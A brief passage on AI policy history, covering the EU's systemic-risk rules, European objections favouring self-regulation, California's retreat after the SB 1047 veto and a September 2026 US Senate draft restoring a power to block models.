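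The EU passed its systemic-risk rules before any AI system had caused a disaster, so a fear can become law without visible victims. France, Germany and Italy had objected to the rules because they wanted companies to regulate themselves. California's lawmakers dropped the power to block a model after the veto of SB 1047, but the US Senate draft of September 2026 brought it back. Negotiators produced that draft two months after the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody has shown that the attack prompted it.
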